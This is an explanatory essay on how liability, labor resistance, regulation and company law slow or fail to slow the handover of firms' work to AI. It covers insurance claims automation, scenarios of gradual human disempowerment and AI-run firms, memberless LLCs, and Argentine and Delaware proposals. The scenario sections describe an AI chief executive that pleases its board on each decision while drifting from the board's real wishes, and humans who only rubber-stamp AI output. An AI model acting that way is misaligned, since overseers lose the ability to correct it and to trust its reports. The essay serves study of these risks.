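# Liability, labor resistance and regulation as brakes on handing company work to AI

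## What does it mean to hand a firm over to AI, and what counts as a brake?

Companies have long given routine work to machines and software. Large language models, AI systems that learn from huge amounts of text, have extended this to work that requires reading, writing and judgment. They answer customers, write code, check invoices and, at some insurers, settle small claims without human review. Handover is the transfer of a firm's tasks and decisions from people to AI systems. It can cover a single task, such as drafting a letter, or the direction of the whole company. In some scenarios, it ends with AI running firms with no real human direction.

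A brake is any force outside the technology itself that slows or stops handover, even when the AI works well. Courts can make a firm pay for its AI's mistakes, unions can strike or bargain, legislatures and regulators can reserve work for people, and customers can take their business elsewhere. A good deal of handover stalls because the AI isn't good enough yet, but that doesn't count as a brake because better engineering can fix it. For example, the German insurer Allianz has an AI assistant for its claims staff that does well on car and property claims but still has trouble with scanned documents in health claims.

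### Four steps in a claims department

Suppose a burst pipe ruins the kitchen floor of a home insurer's customer. The insurer's claims department has to check that the policy covers burst pipes, judge whether the bill is honest, settle on a sum and pay it.

At step 1, AI drafts and staff decide. The system reads the claim, the policy and the plumber's invoice, flags a dishwasher on the invoice that the customer never mentioned, and drafts an email asking about it. A claims handler reads all this and decides. Allianz launched an assistant of this kind for car claims in Austria in 2024. It summarizes the file, compares the claim with the invoices and the policy terms, and suggests what to do next, but the handler still decides on coverage and payment.

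At step 2, AI decides and staff review. The system now sets the sum for the kitchen floor, and people look at cases that seem doubtful, are large or are disputed by the customer. Allianz has reached this point in German pet insurance. Allianz's *For People. For Pets. For Trust* reports that 49.7% of those claims went through fully automatically in 2025 and that the system passes uncertain cases to staff. In Australia, Allianz stops short of step 2 for claims of up to A$500 for food that spoiled in a power cut. Seven AI agents (programs that carry out multi-stage tasks on their own) check the coverage, weather records and signs of fraud, work out a payment and write a summary, and then a person decides whether to pay. Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue* puts the time from filing to the human review at under five minutes.

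So a vet's bill in Germany can go through without anyone looking at it, while a person approves A$250 of spoiled food in Adelaide. There is no obvious technical reason for the difference. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) argue that developers can choose how autonomous an agent is separately from how capable it is. They sort agents by the role left to the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer, who can only watch the logs and press an emergency off-switch. If they are right, a brake such as a damages award can change how much a firm lets an AI do without making the AI any less capable.

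In step 3, AI runs the department. Besides deciding claims, the system distributes the work, chooses the repair contractors, adjusts the threshold for suspecting fraud and picks which cases get a person's attention. Human managers set a budget and some targets and read the monthly figures. Lemonade's *Form 10-K*, the American insurer's annual report for 2025, describes a company close to this step. Its claims bot takes the first report of a loss 96% of the time, and roughly 55% of claims are automated from start to finish. The bot assigns the rest to human experts after comparing their specialties, qualifications, workloads and schedules. It may settle only the claims it has authority to settle.

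At step 4, AI directs the firm while people hold the titles. The insurer still has a board, a chief executive and a head of claims. The AI works out which regions to leave, what to charge and how hard to fight burst-pipe claims, and the officers sign off because they have no independent grounds for refusing and the advice has usually been good. *AI is the Strategy* (Bohnsack and de Wet, 2025) describes an "autonomous business model" in which AI agents handle the daily running of the business while owners and leaders still set the goals and limits. Its real-world example is Swan AI, an Israeli sales-software startup whose three founders aim for $30 million in annual recurring revenue without hiring another employee. That would be step 3 across an entire, very small company. Step 4 begins when the people stop choosing the goals. Outsiders may not notice, since the organization chart looks the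 same as before.

A firm can be at different steps in different departments, and firms in one industry can move in opposite directions. Agency Checklists (2026) reported that the claim call center staff at the American insurer Travelers had shrunk by a third and that the company planned to merge four centers into two. In June OpenAI (2026), which supplies the technology, described a fully autonomous voice system that Travelers customers talk to after a car accident. Claims Journal's *Agentic Intelligence for Claims Dominates New Tech Launches* (2026) covered a vendor's "end-to-end AI workforce" for complex injury claims. Four days earlier, Claims Journal had reported that State Farm, another large American insurer, would add 3,000 claims jobs.

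### How far firms had got by December 2026

Most firms were at step 1 or had not started. In the US, 25.0% of business establishments used AI and 28.2% expected to be using it within six months, according to Census Bureau survey figures that Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, took from a Goldman Sachs report. Use also tended to be shallow. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper covering November 2025 to January 2026, found that 57% of the firms using AI had it in three or fewer business functions and that 66% used it only to support people in their tasks. The paper also found that 2% of firms had cut jobs because of AI.

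AI use is more common among larger firms and in finance and insurance. About 40% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI by October 2026, according to Willison (2026), *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*. In May, 33.9% of finance and insurance businesses used it, compared with 19.8% of all businesses (U.S. Census Bureau, *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users*, 2026).

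These numbers depend heavily on who answers and what they are asked. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that 69% of firms used AI, though nine in ten executives reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. The Census Bureau broadened its question in November 2025 from AI "in producing goods or services" to AI in any business function. Since October 19, 2026, because of an executive order, it has asked about "Super Intelligence" instead, and nobody yet knows whether the new wording changes the answers. More importantly, a count of users does not distinguish a firm where one clerk drafts emails with a chatbot from Lemonade. The 66% in the Census paper comes closest to a count of firms at step 1, but none of these surveys counts the firms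 at steps 3 and 4.

Lichtenberg reports that Goldman's economists counted 208,000 layoffs that companies blamed on AI between May 2023 and October 2026. That count has a similar gap, because it leaves out departments that shrink when nobody replaces the people who leave.

### Three kinds of brake

A cost brake makes handover more expensive but leaves the firm free to go ahead, however large the cost. Suppose the insurer's AI wrongly refuses the burst-pipe claim. The customer may sue and win damages, and other customers may read about the case and leave. Lemonade warns its investors that its algorithms might misprice policies or overpay claims, and that wrongly denying claims or paying them late could seriously harm the business. The size of these costs depends on liability law and on how often the AI errs.

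A human-required rule is a law or contract that requires a human to hold a post, make a decision or approve it. Since January 2025, California has required health insurers to have a licensed physician or another qualified health professional make any decision to deny care as medically unnecessary. AI can still read the file, summarize it and recommend a denial. Allianz's practice in Australia, where a person decides every food-spoilage payment, may look the same to a customer, but the company presents it as its own principle of good governance. A firm can drop a principle it adopted voluntarily, unless a regulator, a union or its customers hold the firm to it.

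A prohibition forbids using AI for a task at all, even with human approval. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, bans AI that does people serious harm by exploiting their vulnerabilities. An insurer may not use a chatbot that exploits an elderly claimant's confusion to push through a ruinous settlement, even under human supervision. Bans like this one cover particular abuses and don't stop an insurer from handing the ordinary work of its claims department to AI.

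Customers can apply only cost brakes, because they can only complain or leave. Courts apply cost brakes when they award damages, and they also enforce rules and bans that others have written. Legislatures and regulators have the widest choice, since they can impose a fine, require a human or enact a ban. A union can impose costs by striking, and it can write a prohibition or a rule requiring a human into a collective agreement, a contract that binds one or more employers for a fixed term. When the term ends, the union has to win the clause again.

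Some existing law speeds up the move to AI, even though other law slows it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper on how people could lose influence through many small steps of AI adoption, points out that human labor comes with minimum wages, safety standards, social security contributions and income tax, while AI systems are relatively free of such burdens. An insurer that replaces a claims handler with software therefore avoids some of these costs.

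### How a brake fails

Some failures happen in the open and leave traces, such as a vote or a new address, that let a researcher date them. A legislature repeals the rule, a regulator grants an exemption, or a union contract runs out. The insurer may also get around a rule still in force by moving its claims decisions to a place or legal form with looser rules, which economists call regulatory arbitrage.

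Other brakes remain formally in force after the human has stopped deciding. If the law requires a handler to approve every refusal, and the insurer sends one handler 400 refusals a day, the handler has 72 seconds for each in an eight-hour day. The handler has become a human in name only, meaning a person whose approval the rules require but who does not change what the AI decides. The department complies with a rule written for step 2 but operates at step 3.

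Feng and colleagues list "meaningless rubber stamping" among the unsolved problems of agents that need a user's approval, because users who lose interest approve with less care. They also observe that an agent that needs only a simple approval to proceed has risks similar to those of an agent that needs none. If a handler never overturns a decision, the approval records don't show whether the handler stopped reading or the AI was right every time. One way to find out would be to add some wrong decisions and count how many the handler catches.

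### Holding and delaying

A brake holds if it survives as AI's cost advantage grows. It only delays if a large enough advantage overcomes it.

Some invented numbers show the difference for a cost brake. Suppose a claim costs the insurer $200 to process with staff and $150 with AI, but expected damages and lost customers add $80 to the AI's cost. The AI then costs $230, so the staff keep the work. If the AI's own cost falls to $20, its total cost is $100, and the insurer hands the work over even though the brake still adds $80. To keep the work with staff, that $80 would have to grow as the AI gets cheaper, or start out larger than the most the AI could ever save. The AI can save at most $200 in processing costs, the full cost of using staff, but it could be worth more if it also won customers by settling claims faster.

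Firms cannot lawfully pay to ignore prohibitions or rules that require a human, so these rules have no price in this sense. But as AI's cost advantage grows, the insurer has more to gain by lobbying for repeal, moving the work elsewhere or reducing the review to a signature. Such a rule passes the test only if it stays in force, still covers the work and leaves a person deciding, even when the savings from replacing that person have become very large.

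A lasting brake would matter to people who worry that firms will drift away from human direction, because it would keep someone with the power to refuse inside the firm, however cheap AI becomes. If a brake only delays the handover, other safeguards would have to be ready before the delay ends.

*Gradual Disempowerment* argues that companies that keep strict human oversight would probably fall behind those that give it up, perhaps so far that they could no longer compete. This argument is based on incentives rather than measurements, and it assumes that some rivals can escape the brake. If every insurer that sells policies in a state must have a person approve refusals, none falls behind the others by obeying.

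The timing of a shift to AI is harder to predict than its direction. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) presents an economic model of how firms combine people and machines. In one version, each firm gradually lowers its human share as AI improves. In another, the industry has already split into human-only and machine-only firms, and a small improvement in AI can wipe out all the human-only firms at once if it makes machine production cheaper than human production. If real industries split this way, the fact that a brake had seemed to work for years would be little evidence that it would work the next year.

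## What do scenarios of AI-run firms expect to happen to the brakes?

No survey counts the firms at steps 3 and 4, so most ideas about how the brakes would work there come from scenarios, which are invented accounts of the future. Four of them deal with AI-run firms at some length. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (March 2021), by the AI safety researcher Andrew Critch, contains several short stories in which automated companies crowd out human ones. *A brief history of the automated corporation* is written as a history from 2041. *A History of the Future, 2025-2040* (2025), by a blogger who writes as L Rudolf L, follows politics and business through 15 years in deliberately specific detail. *Gradual Disempowerment* argues in general terms and sets no dates.

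A scenario can show how one event might lead to another, but it is not evidence that it will. Agreement among these four also means less than it seems to, because their writers share ideas. *Gradual Disempowerment* quotes a later version of Critch's story, and one of its two lead authors, Raymond Douglas, commented on the automated corporation story. Detail can also mislead, because it makes a story more vivid but less probable. A story with ten steps, each 90% likely given the ones before, has about a 35% chance of coming true in full. Scenarios are useful as a source of claims that evidence could contradict.

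### Leaving for looser rules

In Critch's "production web" scenario, technology companies sell management software that studies a company's cash flow and communications and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers soon let it run their staff. Companies that don't adopt it fall behind their competitors, so it spreads to nearly every industry, and some companies replace even the chief executive. The most automated companies negotiate fastest and trade increasingly with each other, until they need nothing from anyone outside the web.

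Critch tells this story several times and changes who does what. In one version, the companies find banks too slow and switch to digital currencies, which leaves auditors without a paper trail. In another, some banks automate themselves to handle the flow of transactions, and the companies move their accounts to those banks. Regulators then demand regular reports on what the companies spend, how the spending serves their business objectives and how those objectives will benefit society.

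In one scenario, regulation still fails as a brake because some countries loosen their rules to attract automated companies. Those countries' output, export revenue and supply of goods boom, and stricter countries either relax their rules or "fall behind in significance". When people later ask their governments to shut down the web of automated companies, officials see no way to do it short of civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them.

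Critch retells the story to illustrate what he calls a robust agent-agnostic process, one that tends to play out the same way whichever people, firms or machines carry out the steps. Here competitive pressure drives the process. If he is right, a brake on one firm or profession would change little beyond the order of events. He compares this to a group walking to a restaurant, where it can be easier to talk the whole group out of going than to hold back one member.

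Rudolf expects a similar but temporary flight. Between 2030 and 2033, many AI-run companies move to less regulated places, accept slightly weaker open-source models and serve their customers from there. The movement reverses once the United States and China start subsidizing robots. Rudolf also imagines India, Bangladesh and Brazil banning robots and neural networks (the technology behind modern AI) altogether. To do so, they shut off almost all cross-border trade, which keeps out competition and allows the ban to last.

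The testable claim is that AI-run firms gather where the rules are loosest and that strict countries then relax theirs. A brake fails only if both happen. A government can also apply its rule to anything sold in its country, so that an insurer that moves its claims AI abroad still needs a person to approve each refusal. None of the scenarios explains why governments would fail to do this. Critch mentions research on historical races to the top and to the middle, which suggests that competition between countries need not loosen rules.

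### Keeping the human and losing the decision

In *A brief history of the automated corporation*, the first companies without human workers appear in 2032 and are mostly gimmicks. Automated management then spreads within a few years, and by 2041 a clear majority of new companies are essentially AI-run. Company law has hardly changed by then. Several countries still require human officers, and all but two small countries require human directors. These officers and directors increasingly let AI do much or all of their work, so AI can run companies without the requirements being repealed.

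Rudolf gives a political reason for keeping such rules. In the scenario's late 2020s, American politicians campaign to require humans "in the loop" in many corporate and government functions. Critics object that people will just rubber-stamp the AI's output and collect a salary. The cleverer defenders reply that this is the point, because the salaries serve as a basic income in a country that can't yet afford to pay one openly. The campaign's opponents win the White House in 2028, but the European Union passes a milder law.

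In Rudolf's scenario, by about 2030 many office workers in rich countries hold a team meeting, check on the AIs, approve whatever the law or a contract requires them to, and finish work within a few hours. Executives complain about the rules in public and admit off the record that the humans aren't really in the loop. They can't easily drop the pretense, because government-mandated AIs monitor compliance.

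A rule that keeps people in paid jobs may last longer than one that only slows firms down, because those people will defend it. But they want the salary, and they could keep it without ever refusing a claim. The monitoring might not help much either. Software could confirm that a handler in the burst-pipe department opened every file, but would have more trouble confirming that the handler decided anything.

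Both scenarios therefore predict that the humans a rule requires will overrule the AI less and less often, even though the rule doesn't change. Researchers could test this on directors as well as claims handlers by planting bad recommendations and counting how many they reject.

### Damages that don't deter

In Critch's story, liability hardly restrains the automated companies. They sell so many cheap goods that nobody can make a legal case against them, because the legal system relies on the consumer welfare standard, which judges business conduct mainly by its effect on customers. But that standard belongs to competition law. A customer whose insurer wrongly refuses a burst-pipe claim would sue for breach of contract, and low premiums would be no defense. The story therefore explains why antitrust might fail, but gives much less reason to expect damages awards to fail.

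*A brief history of the automated corporation* describes a scenario in which, after a wave of scandals and lawsuits in 2036, the United States and the European Union make suppliers of AI services liable, sometimes criminally, if their services help a client break the law. The main suppliers respond by prohibiting such uses. A grey market of small suppliers then offers weaker AI without the restrictions, and some firms use it for work that benefits from a lack of scruples. When a client gets caught, the small supplier goes bankrupt, though its owners had correctly judged the risk worth taking.

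Suppose a supplier's owners invest $1 million, take out $500,000 in profit a year and face a 10% yearly risk of a $20 million judgment. Expected damages are $2 million a year, four times the profit, so a supplier that had to pay in full would close. But a bankrupt company can pay only what it has, so the owners risk only their $1 million. Their expected loss is $100,000 a year, less than the profit, and the business remains worth running.

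In the same story, researchers in 2041 find that automated firms cause significantly less harm of the kind people can sue over than the human-run firms they replaced. If that happened, expected damages would encourage handing work to AI instead of discouraging it, because the insurer would pay less in court with AI than with staff. This claim is easier to check than most in the scenarios, because an insurer or a regulator could compare successful complaints per thousand decisions with and without AI.

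### Workers and customers with less to withhold

People influence companies by striking, boycotting, choosing where to work and buying from firms they approve of. *Gradual Disempowerment* argues that each of these weakens as AI spreads. A union loses leverage if the employer can replace its members with AI. An industry that people avoid working in can use AI instead. People who have lost their wages have less money to withhold in a boycott.

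In Rudolf's scenario, firms rarely fire large numbers of people, even once they could. They are already profitable, they can't tell which employees hold knowledge the company depends on, and mass layoffs bring online mobs and resistance from staff. Instead, they stop hiring, leave retirees' posts empty and replace foreign contractors, whose loss causes no political trouble at home. Labor resistance protects the people who already have jobs, while the next generation finds no openings.

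Strikes do succeed in one industry, media, where unions help to keep AI out of Hollywood, journalism and publishing. But by 2029 those businesses survive mainly on the nostalgia of rich older people, because audiences have switched to cheap AI-made entertainment produced elsewhere.

It follows that strikers should win less where AI can do their work, and that hiring and outsourcing should fall well before layoffs rise. The second pattern alone would be weak evidence, since firms also cut hiring when business is slow.

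A reviewer of Critch's post doubted the scenarios' assumption that a large part of the economy always makes the most efficient change available, arguing that big companies can stay inefficient for a long time and that customers may push back. The reviewer still considered the post one of the most important on AI risk and expected that more work on the scenarios could answer most of these doubts. The objection at least affects timing. In *A brief history of the automated corporation*, slow adopters fail during the mid and late 2030s because they can't compete on price, but an insurer with loyal customers and little competition might hold out for much longer.

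### Firms that rewrite their rules

Besides dodging the brakes or leaving them in place only in name, firms can change them, according to *Gradual Disempowerment*. A firm that replaces staff with AI makes more money, and it can spend some of that money on lobbying, campaign donations, advertising and media. Looser rules and a friendlier public then allow more replacement, which brings in more money. The paper cites the precedent of the tobacco industry, which spent decades using its wealth to influence policy and attitudes to smoking.

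The paper argues that AI also changes the incentives of the state, which is usually expected to restrain such firms. A state funded by taxes on AI profits depends less on its citizens' work, so it has less reason to listen to them. States funded by oil revenue already show this tendency. Relying on the state to correct the economy therefore places more demands on an institution that is itself under pressure.

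*Gradual Disempowerment* recommends mandatory human oversight of critical decisions, limits on AI autonomy in some areas and progressive taxes on AI revenue. It predicts that the limits will mostly be stopgaps, since firms gain by getting around them and countries that adopt them may end up poorer and weaker than those that don't.

In Critch's fastest story, automated organizations build free housing for huge numbers of people, which lowers house prices. To keep homeowners from pressing for regulation, the organizations give many of them cars, yachts and sometimes new houses. Governments act slowly because the organizations seem to be doing good.

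If the argument is right, firms should spend more to fight rules that require human workers as the savings from AI grow, and the rules should loosen where firms spend most. It would be hard to show that the spending loosened the rules, because firms also spend most where they already expect to win. Governments did eventually tax and restrict cigarettes, so the tobacco precedent is better evidence that firms can delay regulation for a long time than that they can escape it permanently.

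### Why would owners let it happen?

In a comment on Critch's post, Paul Christiano, who researches AI alignment (getting AI systems to do what people want), asked why a firm aligned with its shareholders would ever stop serving them. If its AI chief executive saw trouble ahead, he asked, why wouldn't it explain the problem to the board?

Critch answered that the board would already have given up that conversation. At first the AI meets the directors regularly, and they correct its course. These meetings slow the company down, so the directors tell the AI to carry on without checking in. The AI may even warn that its decisions will match their wishes less closely. The directors accept this because rival boards are doing the same. Every board would like all boards to stop, but they can't agree to do so, and Critch named antitrust law as one obstacle.

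Christiano disagreed, replying that an AI that keeps the board happy with each decision while drifting away from what the board really wants is a standard example of a misaligned system, and that the remedy is to build a better one. He also thought Critch had overestimated the competitive pressure. He estimated that if the average owner reinvests 99% of income and a more generous owner reinvests 95%, the generous owner's share of the world would fall by about half while the economy grew 10,000-fold. The loss is smaller if the growth rate of wealth is proportional to the share of income reinvested. The generous owner's wealth then grows by a factor of 10,000 to the power 0.95/0.99, or roughly 6,900, which means losing about a third of the original share.

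Critch thought that small advantages would add up. In his example, a business culture that cares only about efficiency takes hold in one country and makes that country stronger, and a rival then lets the same culture grow at home to keep up. Another commenter, Carl Shulman, doubted that governments would let this happen. By his figures, the United States, its NATO allies, Japan and China account for roughly two-fifths of the world economy and a larger share of the AI industry, and they have regulated companies for reasons much less serious than extinction. Honest AI advisers would also warn these governments about unregulated havens.

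Christiano mostly objects to the prediction of disaster. He accepted that a firm serving its shareholders perfectly well would also be fully automated and trade with the other automated firms. So Critch could be right that the brakes will fail even if Christiano is right that the owners will still get what they want.

How long a board keeps checking its AI probably depends on how much work each check takes. If a few people can do it in two days, the firm gains very little by skipping it, and a law requiring it would be easy to obey. If checks take more work as the AI becomes more capable, the board will be more tempted to skip them. Firms' records could show which is happening, since they contain the date of each check and the hours spent on it.

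### Speed, order and harm

| Scenario | Pace | What gives way first | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critch, version in which banks adapt | A few years to replace most workers in the web | Strict national rules | Human extinction |
| *A brief history of the automated corporation* | First fully automated firms in 2032, most new firms AI-run by 2041 | Human managers' control of daily work | Fewer harms that people can sue over, but widespread unethical conduct |
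| Rudolf | Empty sign-offs by about 2030, AI in effect running everything by 2040 | The required human's actual judgment | Great wealth, almost no human say, atrocities in some dictatorships |
| *Gradual Disempowerment* | Gradual, no dates | No fixed order; workers and consumers lose leverage as AI replaces labor | Permanent loss of human influence, possibly extinction |

The brakes fare badly in all four scenarios, so the large differences between the endings depend more on what the automated firms go on to do. In Critch's story they use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen. In *A brief history of the automated corporation* they mostly sell things to people, and regulators keep some real power over them. Regulators break up monopolies more readily than before, because splitting an automated firm usually wastes less, and Estonia builds automated regulators to keep pace with automated companies.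 This scenario is the mildest of the four and is intended as an exploration, not a prediction.

Critch's own estimates were much more pessimistic. In the 2021 discussion, he gave at least a 10% chance that competing cultures would gradually give up control of their technology until humanity died out this century. In a 2024 post that *Gradual Disempowerment* quotes, he gave a 50% chance that humanity would die out as a result of gradually ceding control to AI. Neither figure comes from a calculation that others could repeat.

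The speed of the change affects how a brake fails as well as when. In Critch's fastest story, automated organizations have made deals with almost every major company by day 150, before governments have organized any response. A legislature that needs two years to pass a law would be too late to find out whether it works. In Rudolf's scenario, the change takes more than a decade, which leaves time to pass laws, monitor compliance and fight elections over the result. It also gives firms time to learn how little review they can do and still meet a signature requirement.

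## Must a company have a human in charge?

Company law divides control of a firm among owners, directors and officers. Owners (shareholders in a corporation, members in a limited liability company) put up the capital and usually choose who runs the firm. Directors make or supervise major decisions, and officers such as the chief executive handle daily business. Whether a human must fill a role and make its decisions depends on the role and the type of company. The rules are looser than a blanket requirement for humans in every role, which would prevent AI from directing a firm.

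### The board and what it can delegate

Delaware's law matters more than any other American state's because over two-thirds of Fortune 500 companies are incorporated there (Quinn, 2026, *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*). Its corporation statute requires a board with at least one director, and every director must be a natural person, meaning a human rather than a company or other legal entity. Corporate laws across the United States contain the same rule, and many of the reasons for it are historical (Daeenabi, 2025, *Beyond Human Oversight*). Britain requires every company to have at least one human director, and Germany requires everyone on a stock corporation's management board to be human.

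Delaware's statute lets a board manage the business itself or direct others who manage it. The board can therefore hand almost everything to officers and employees, who can hand it on to software. The statute also protects directors who rely in good faith on the company's records and on advice from people they reasonably consider experts. Because the statute refers to advice from a "person", it is unclear how far this protection covers advice from an AI system. The board must still make some decisions itself, such as approving a merger, and directors have a duty to oversee the company. Delaware courts hold them liable for breaching that duty only if they acted in bad faith, for example by setting up no reporting system or by ignoring obvious warnings.

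An insurer's directors could let AI set premiums, choose which regions to leave and run the claims department, provided they receive reports and vote on the few matters the statute reserves for them. The statute sets no minimum hours for this work, and the directors never have to disagree with the AI. Quinn describes Andon Market, a San Francisco shop launched in April 2026 as an experiment. An AI agent called Luna chooses the stock, sets prices and hires employees, and the shop didn't need a new type of company to do this.

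Some legal scholars want to relax the requirement for human management. Daeenabi would let corporations appoint AI directors alongside human ones and considers this a simple change. Rhee (2025), in *Do AIs Dream of Electric Boards?*, would allow AI managers only in private firms that are not corporations, because mistakes by a corporation's leaders can do more damage to others. Existing law already requires a corporation's managers to be human but lets another company manage a noncorporate firm.

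### A company with no members

The most important noncorporate firm in the United States is the limited liability company, or LLC. It protects its owners from the firm's debts, as a corporation does, but lets them write nearly all of its internal rules themselves in a contract called the operating agreement. Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, has argued since 2014 that this freedom is enough to put software in charge. Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, sets out four steps:

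1. A founder files the papers for an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The founder has the LLC adopt an operating agreement under which the company does whatever a particular software system determines.
3. The founder transfers the system's hardware, and any intellectual property in it, to the LLC.
4. The founder leaves, and the LLC has no members.

In this scheme the legal person is the LLC, not the software. The LLC can own property, sign contracts and sue, and its operating agreement gives the software's output legal effect. No member remains who could change the agreement. The software doesn't need to be intelligent. A program that resells cloud storage would be enough, but it would need some way to hire a lawyer, because a company that fails to answer a lawsuit can lose by default. Bayern suggests that the founder could retain a lawyer from the start, with power only to defend the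 company.

The first three steps are fairly ordinary, and the dispute is mostly about the fourth. More than twenty states base their LLC laws on a model statute that dissolves an LLC after 90 consecutive days without members. But Bayern points out in *Autonomous Legal Entities are Already Possible Under American Law* that this is a default rule, so the operating agreement can lengthen the period or abolish it. New York's statute allows 180 days or any other period the agreement sets.

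### Would a court allow it?

Matt Scherer, Bayern's most persistent critic, argues that the definitions in these statutes rule out a memberless company. New York, for instance, defines an LLC as an organization "of one or more persons". Bayern replies that the definition applies only "unless the context otherwise requires", and that another section of the same law explains when an LLC can continue without members. Virginia lets people form an LLC before it has any members and sets no default time limit for finding one.

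Scherer objects more broadly that courts avoid reading a statute in a way that produces absurd results. Legislators allowed memberless LLCs mainly so that lawyers could keep ready-made companies on the shelf for future clients, and probably none of them had software in mind. Bayern admits that a shelf company differs from one run by software, but asks who would sue and what they could win. Suppose a robot's LLC buys a house for $350,000, and eight months later, when the house is worth $390,000, the neighbors learn who owns it. If a court dissolves the LLC, does the seller get the house back and keep the money? The neighbors may have no claim, since nobody has wronged them.

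This answer defends the company's past deals better than its continued existence, because a court could let the sale stand and still order the LLC to wind up its business. Bayern accepts that the state could seek to dissolve a memberless LLC, as it can any other, though winding up can take years and software might run the company in the meantime. He relies on his reading of the statutes and cites no ruling on an actual software-run company without members.

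He has fallback plans in case courts require an LLC to have members. The founder could create two LLCs, make each a member of the other and leave both. Corporation law stops a company from voting its own shares through another company it controls, but typical LLC statutes have no such ban. Or the founder could recruit 1,000 strangers as members for a small payment each, require 990 of them to agree to any change, and pay 20 to vote no every time. At most 980 would vote yes, so no change could pass. A dishonest founder could also put a false name on the paperwork.

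Other countries are stricter. German lawyers have argued since 1915 about whether a limited company can exist without members. Most now think it can, but only for a transitional period before it dissolves, according to *Company Law and Autonomous Systems*, by Bayern, Burri and colleagues. Within the United States, stricter rules in other states would have little effect if one state's courts accepted Bayern's reading. Under the internal affairs doctrine, American courts apply the law of the state where a company was formed to questions about its internal government. A founder in Ohio could therefore form the company in the most permissive state and still do business in Ohio.

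### Argentina's bill

Argentina's government wants to permit explicitly what Bayern would achieve through drafting. In May 2026, President Javier Milei sent the Senate a bill to replace the general companies law, in force since 1972, according to PYMNTS's *Argentina Drafts Corporate Law That Requires No Human Boss* (2026). The bill would create a "non-human corporation" that AI agents or robots operate and that need not have human shareholders.

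The bill depends on people more than Milei's pitch suggests, according to The Next Web's *Argentina's AI-run companies plan still can't do without humans* (2026). The most autonomous format records the company's structure in software on a blockchain, a shared digital ledger. Even this format needs a human legal representative for any act that requires a person's signature, a human promoter with unlimited liability for the company's obligations at formation, and a human compliance officer wherever money-laundering rules apply. Directors must also answer for the conduct of any AI they set up or oversee.

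This last rule is probably a stronger deterrent than the promoter's liability, which attaches at formation and may not cover debts the company runs up years later. But it could also discourage supervision, because someone who watches the AI closely takes on responsibility for its conduct, while someone who sets it up and walks away might later argue that the system had changed too much for them to be held responsible. Much would depend on how long Argentine courts hold the person who configured the system responsible.

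The historian Yuval Noah Harari objected that removing a clearly accountable human creates the kind of gap in liability that company law exists to prevent. Milei had compared the plan to the Dutch East India Company. Harari pointed out that the company burned down the port of Jayakarta in 1619 and then ruled the region as a private empire. He warned that Buenos Aires might become a "new Batavia", after the colonial city that replaced the port. The example doesn't support his objection very well, because the Dutch company had human directors throughout and they did not prevent the violence. It is better evidence that a company can become too powerful for the law to control, whoever runs it.

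Milei replied that a legal category for AI-run businesses would make them easier to regulate, because officials could deal with a named structure instead of software operating unseen. Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft's AI business, sided with Harari and wrote that AI agents deserve no more legal standing than a laptop.

The Senate was debating the reform on June 24, according to Perfil's *El Senado debate la nueva ley que permitirá crear empresas sin humanos* (2026). In August Milei shared an Economist article about the plan, apparently pleased with the attention even though the article was severely critical, as La Nación's *Milei celebró que hablaran de él en The Economist* (2026) reported. The proposal was still a bill at the end of September, and experts called it a plan for a "laboratory of artificial impunity" in ABC Color's *Milei y su plan de crear un "laboratorio de impunidad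 artificial"* (2026).

### Delaware's sandbox

Delaware has moved more cautiously. In July 2025 its governor signed the General Assembly's *HJR 7*, a resolution directing the state's AI Commission to work with the Secretary of State to design a regulatory sandbox for AI agents. A sandbox is a supervised trial in which a regulator suspends some rules for chosen firms. State senator Stephanie Hansen said in a statement on Delaware News that the trial would test AI agents in corporate governance and put Delaware "ahead of other states".

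The resulting draft for the Delaware General Assembly, *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (June 2026), would create the Artificial Intelligence Company, or AIC, which an AI agent would manage without routine human supervision. The AIC could own property, sue and be sued, and pursue any lawful business except banking. Each would have a single member, which must keep it adequately funded. To enter the sandbox, that member must be a Delaware company or other entity, so an injured customer might have to trace ownership through two entities to find a human being. The applicant must name one individual as a contact for officials and swear that it can shut the agent down.

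A committee with ten voting members, including the Attorney General and the Chief Justice, would admit applicants and could exempt them from state rules, but the agency that enforces a rule could veto an exemption from it. Criminal and consumer-protection law would still apply in full. The sandbox would close 30 months after it opened, so a law that took effect in mid-2027 would allow trials until about the end of 2029.

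The biggest dispute is over who pays when the agent does harm. The member would generally lose only what it had put into the company. TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026) lists exceptions for fraud, willful lawbreaking and activities that the member knew, or should have known, fell outside the company's stated purpose. If an AIC handled burst-pipe claims and its agent wrongly refused thousands of them through poor judgment, none of these exceptions would clearly apply, because handling claims was the company's purpose and nobody intended the errors. Andrew Baker, a law professor at Berkeley, considered this limit on liability too generous and its justification underdeveloped.

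The bill's main drafter, John Mark Zeberkiewicz, told Spotlight Delaware that this protection was the incentive to take part and that it worked like any LLC's. The comparison is accurate for the owner, but an ordinary LLC usually also has human managers, whom a victim can sue for their own wrongdoing, and an AIC would have none.

In *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026), the head of the AI company Norm Ai and Delaware's Secretary of State defend the plan by arguing that autonomous business will happen with or without it. They warn that without a recognized legal form, such business will move offshore and onto anonymous networks that no court can reach. Recognition, they say, gives victims "a defined target" for damages. They add that an AIC would have to keep a log of its activities and tell the people it deals with that it is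 a test and how to complain.

The public would see less of this record than state officials would. The draft requires committee members to keep the records they receive confidential, and it would exempt many records from Delaware's freedom of information law, as Quinn notes. Outside researchers might be unable to check whether AI-run companies had harmed more or fewer people than human-run ones, which is one of the main things a trial could establish.

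Opposition to the draft has reached Washington. On October 26, James Comer, the Republican chair of the House Oversight Committee, asked Delaware's governor for documents on safety assessments and the industry's involvement, and warned that his investigation could lead to federal limits on state AI initiatives. As of November 19, nobody had introduced the draft in the General Assembly, where members expect to consider it in 2027.

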